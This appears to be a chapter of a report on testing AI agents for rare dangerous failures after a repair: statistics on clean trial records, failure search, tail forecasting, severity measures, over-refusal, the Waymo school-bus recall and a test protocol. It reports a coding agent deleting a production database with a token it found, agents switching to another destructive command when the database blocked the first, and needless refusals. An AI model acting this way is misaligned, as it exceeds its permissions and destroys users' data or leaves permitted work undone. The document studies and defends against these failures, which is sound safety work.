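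One paper analyzes tests in which an agent must pass a series of milestones to complete a dangerous task. It shows that how much a record of failed attempts proves depends on whether each failure erases the agent's progress. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure sends it back to the start, the record supports, with 97.5 percent confidence, the claim that it has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. A coding agent that saves a token in its notes keeps its progress, because its next session starts one step closer to the deletion.

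A clean record also applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. Further training creates a new model, so the count of clean trials starts again at zero. The Pong experiments by Saunders and colleagues showed that a mistake that has almost disappeared can become likely again while an agent is learning. A developer who adds old trials to new ones assumes that the update did not make the mistake more likely, which is what the test should establish.

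### Searching for failures

Random testing spends most of its time on situations the agent handles easily. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, looked for failures more efficiently in agents that almost never failed. One agent controlled a simulated humanoid body that had to stay standing from a random starting pose. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000. That is too few falls to train a predictor on, so they used records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often:

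1. During training, they recorded each starting pose, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent fell.
2. They trained a network to predict the probability of a fall from this information.
3. To test the finished agent, they drew many random poses, which costs almost nothing, and ran the agent only from the pose with the highest predicted risk.
4. They repeated this with new poses until the agent fell.

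The predictor can be useful even if it gets the overall rate wrong. If it overestimates every risk by a factor of 1,000, it still ranks the poses in the right order.

They ran the same comparison with a simulated racing car, where a failure was any collision with a wall. The table gives the number of episodes each approach needed, with medians over five agents for the first failure:

| Goal | Random testing | With the predictor |
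|---|---|---|
| Find a fall by the humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Find a crash by the car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Estimate the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Estimate the car's failure rate within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |

The predictor reduced the effort of finding a fall by a median factor of 3,100. The search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

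Estimating an agent's real failure rate from deliberately dangerous tests requires the same importance weighting that corrects for oversampling rare events in training. Suppose a stray token appears in 1 percent of a coding agent's real sessions but in half of its tests. Each test with a token then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the agent deletes a database in 10 of 1,000 tests, all with a token, the estimated real rate is 10 × 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 5,000. The estimate may be too low if the predictor overlooks some kind of failure, because the tests will then rarely include it.

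Uesato and colleagues also tried restarting the agent from every situation where it had failed during training. On the humanoid, they found a new fall after a median of 10,000 episodes, but they found none for one of the five agents. That agent had learned to handle the poses it had fallen from but still fell from others. A test that only repeats the PocketOS session could miss the remaining danger in the same way.

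Their method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to how the finished agent fails. For a coding agent, the obvious weaker agent is the version from before the lesson. But a lesson may replace one failure with another. Kaya and colleagues saw agents switch to a different destructive command when the database rejected the first. A predictor trained on the old failures might not rank the new ones highly.

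Testers can also use what they know about the task. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start with the hardest conditions, such as a pole that is already tipping over, and spread later tests as widely as possible. They tried this on four agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. For comparison, they also ran several methods that look for failures where the agent earns low rewards, among them MDPFuzz. The average number of tests before the first failure was:

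| Task | Random testing | Hardest conditions first | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 492 | 63 | 2,341 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 533 | 70 | 616 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
| Walking with a humanoid body | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 |

In the pole task, every successful run earned the same reward, so MDPFuzz could not use reward to guide its search for failures. The same problem may arise with a coding agent if a near miss earns as much as careful work. In the valley task, MDPFuzz was much faster because low rewards surrounded the failures and the testers had guessed the hardest starting point slightly wrong. In the humanoid task, MDPFuzz's lead over two other reward-guided methods could be due to chance.

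According to Kaur's analysis, the value of a search that finds nothing depends on how much more often the search succeeds against an unsafe agent than against a safe one. The result does not by itself give a failure rate. Suppose a search succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe agents and 10 percent of safe ones. One unsuccessful attempt then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the search succeeds against 90 percent of both, an unsuccessful attempt provides no evidence. A developer can roughly estimate a search's power by running it against the agent from before the lesson.

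### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Tests can contain useful information about rare failures even if none occurs. A language model gives every possible action a probability, so a tester can record how close it came to issuing a deletion command. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, study a method that turns each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and extrapolates from the ten highest scores in the test. If S(τ) is the share of cases with a score above τ, the method assumes that in the tail

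ln S(τ) ≈ aτ + b.

Suppose 1,000 tests suggest the first two rows below. The straight line then gives the other two:

| Share of cases | Score above | Probability of deletion above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −3 | 0.0000002% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1 | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |

The agent might well delete nothing in all 1,000 tests, but the forecast is that a company running 100,000 sessions would encounter a case where the agent has a more than one-in-three chance of deleting something.

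Schwarzer and Niekum show that such forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer error. They are too low when real use includes a rare, very dangerous type of case that the test set lacks. The PocketOS session may be an example. If no test contains an account-wide token, the highest scores come from ordinary work, and extrapolating from them is a poor guide to sessions with such a token.

They also trained models to have more predictable failures. The training loss was the squared difference between the forecast and actual worst scores in a larger set of cases. Alone, this loss often made models predictable by making them worse, so they added a rule that blocked any change that would raise the risk on a case. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret from rare prompts optimized to extract it. The training reduced the forecast's squared error on the worst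 prompt about 60-fold, compared with less than 20-fold for ordinary fine-tuning on the same cases. Both methods made leaks about equally unlikely. In a grid game with rare layouts full of traps, the new training reduced the error 14-fold and fine-tuning reduced it 15-fold. A simple correction to the forecasts raised these reductions to 52-fold and 26-fold.

The main language model had only 0.6 billion weights, and the improvement was smaller in a model with 8 billion. Schwarzer and Niekum also designed the rare dangers in both experiments. For a coding agent, the method is better suited to choosing which cases need more testing than to certifying a failure rate.

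### Severity needs its own measure

Two agents with the same number of errors can do very different amounts of harm. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open language models and rated each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). The analysis borrows a formula from earthquake research,

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b·m,

where N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. A small b means that severe errors are not much rarer than mild ones.

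DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6 percent of the questions wrongly, but their errors became rarer with severity at different rates. Each additional point of severity reduced the number of errors by a factor of 4.5 for DeepSeek (b = 0.66) and 13 for Ministral (b = 1.12). If both made the same number of errors at the start of this range, DeepSeek would make almost nine times as many as Ministral two points higher.

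Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had similar error rates but clearly different values of b by human ratings, and 31 did when language models judged the answers. The lower count is probably safer, because the human ratings covered only 15 of the models, with about 35 answers each. The comparison also depends on the rating scale, since using five levels instead of nine produced a ranking by b that hardly resembled the original. And b describes only how quickly errors become rarer as severity increases, so a developer still has to count the severe ones.

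Wang then tried to predict how many severe errors models would make on hard questions from their errors on easy ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models and too low for 17. Mild errors were also mostly failures to retrieve a fact (71 percent), while the largest group of severe errors was fabrications (39 percent). Wang tested answers to questions, not actions, but the result is a reason not to estimate a coding agent's risk of destroying data from its rate of misspelled variable names.

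Testers can rate the severity of an agent's errors by their actual consequences, such as how many customers lost data and whether a backup survived. Reporting the number of errors at each severity level keeps a fall in routine errors from hiding a rise in destructive ones.

### Measuring excess caution

Needless refusals are easier to measure than disasters because they happen more often. With 300 safe requests and a refusal rate of about 10 percent, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. The choice of requests matters more than their number. Before retraining, the guard that Ming and colleagues studied blocked harmless role-play far more often than harmless requests about gambling, so a test with only one of these would have been misleading.

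Safety and completed work also need separate scores. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents with 300 pairs of tasks, withholds different combinations of the evidence that an agent needs to act safely. It then sorts the tasks into those where the agent acts unsafely even with all the evidence, those where it does so only when some is missing, and those where it never does. If an agent always refused, every task would fall into the last group, but a separate score for legitimate completion would show that it had completed none of them. A tester could adapt this design to deletions by removing the word "production" from a volume's name and seeing whether the agent finds out what the volume contains, deletes it without checking, or gives up.

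Some agents become stuck after repeated punishment. In *The Agency Circuit*, Shahid (2026) describes a 20-by-20 grid with a goal worth 10 points and a trap zone in the middle, where agents lose points on every move. Over ten runs, a standard deep Q-network and a version with a curiosity bonus reached the goal in close to 0 percent of episodes. Once inside the zone, they typically stayed for nearly the whole episode of up to 500 steps. The penalty for each move in the zone is 0.1 points in the text but 2 in a diagram, so its size is uncertain. Leaving is better with either penalty, however, because a stuck agent loses points on every step.

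Shahid's remedy is a second network that estimates how much punishment lies ahead and forces a random move when the estimate passes a threshold. This restored a high success rate, but the designer had to mark the trap zone in advance, and random actions would be dangerous for a coding agent with access to a database. The two measurements are easier to apply to other agents. A tester can record the share of jobs an agent finishes and how long it repeats itself without making progress.

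### School buses after a software fix

Waymo's self-driving taxis repeated a dangerous mistake after a repair. In December 2025, the company recalled its software because cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A test that checked only whether the car stopped could have missed this fault. According to the report, all the affected cars had already received the corrected software.

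The early evidence of recurrence was ambiguous. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator to Waymo, mentions 19 violations documented by the Austin school district. The district's lawyer wrote that five of them came after Waymo's November 5 letter offering reassurance about software updates (quoted in Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). But Waymo said it finished the fix on November 17 (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), so some or all of the five could have involved cars without it.

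The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the violations happened after the software fix, which Waymo dates to November 2025.

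The violations therefore continued after the fix, but the fix may still have reduced their rate. Suppose the cars made 20 violations in 100,000 encounters with stopped buses before the fix and 30 in a million afterwards. Most of the violations would have come after the fix, even though the rate had fallen by 85 percent. The regulator is still investigating the causes, and a different fault may have caused some of the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but violations can go uncited. A lower rate is still a failure for a mistake that should not happen twice, and judging how serious a failure requires counting the encounters as well as the violations.

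### A test protocol for the deleted-database agent

A company whose agent has deleted a production database could test the repaired version in a simulated copy of its hosting platform. The copy would have invented customer data, working credentials and a deletion call that takes effect immediately. After each run, a program would check which data are gone. The company would keep the model, prompt, memory and tools fixed and set the passing scores before testing. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own calibration.

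The following numbers are a reasonable starting point:

| Part of the test | Runs | Passing mark |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats of the failure | 300, starting when the agent finds the token | No deletion |
| Related dangers | 3,000 different cases | No irreversible loss |
| Look-alike cases | 300 safe deletions | Completion at most 5 points lower than before the lesson |
| Old skills | 1,000 ordinary tasks | Completion at most 2 points lower than before the lesson |
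| Retest after further training | All 4,600, with new variants | The same marks |

Testers should also run the test on the version of the agent from before the lesson. If that version deletes the volume in half of the exact repeats, an agent that had learned nothing would get through five repeats without deleting it only about 3 percent of the time. If the earlier version never deletes the volume, the simulation has failed to reproduce the danger, and a clean record for the repaired agent is weak evidence that the lesson worked.

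Starting each test at the dangerous moment greatly reduces the number of runs needed. By the rule of three, 300 clean repeats show that the agent deletes the volume less than 1 percent of the time after finding such a token. If one real session in 100 contains such a token, deletions by this route happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions. Showing this with ordinary runs would take 30,000 of them. The estimate assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a staged session as in one it reached by itself, so some runs should also begin with the original request.

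The related dangers should include other customers' databases, file storage, backups, different commands with the same effect, and cases where a label is missing. The company could draw half of the cases at random and choose the rest by searching for the riskiest ones. The rule of three applies only to the random half, where 1,500 clean runs would put the failure rate for such cases below 0.2 percent. If a language model writes all the cases from 30 templates, though, the company has only about 30 independent examples of any danger that depends on the template. Even if every run is clean, up to about one template in ten could still be dangerous. The cases should also be separate from the probes used to admit a written lesson, because the company kept that lesson for doing well on them.

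For look-alike cases, the company could have a user ask the agent to delete junk test data in staging and expired records in a live database. It should count needless questions separately from refusals, which are much worse for the user. Both versions of the agent should attempt the same 1,000 ordinary tasks. If their results differ on 100 of them, the margin of error on the change in completion rate is about 2 percentage points, so a smaller loss of skill would be hard to detect.

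The company repeats the test after every change to the weights, and after any large rewrite of the prompt or memory. Frequent retests give a bad version more chances to pass by luck. If 12 monthly versions each have a 1 percent chance of deleting the volume on any exact repeat, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one version gets through all 300 repeats without deleting it. Raising the number of repeats to about 550 reduces that chance to 5 percent. At ten minutes per run, the original 4,600 runs take about 770 hours of agent time, or less than eight hours with 100 copies running in parallel. If a new version fails, the company can keep using the previous one while it looks for the cause.
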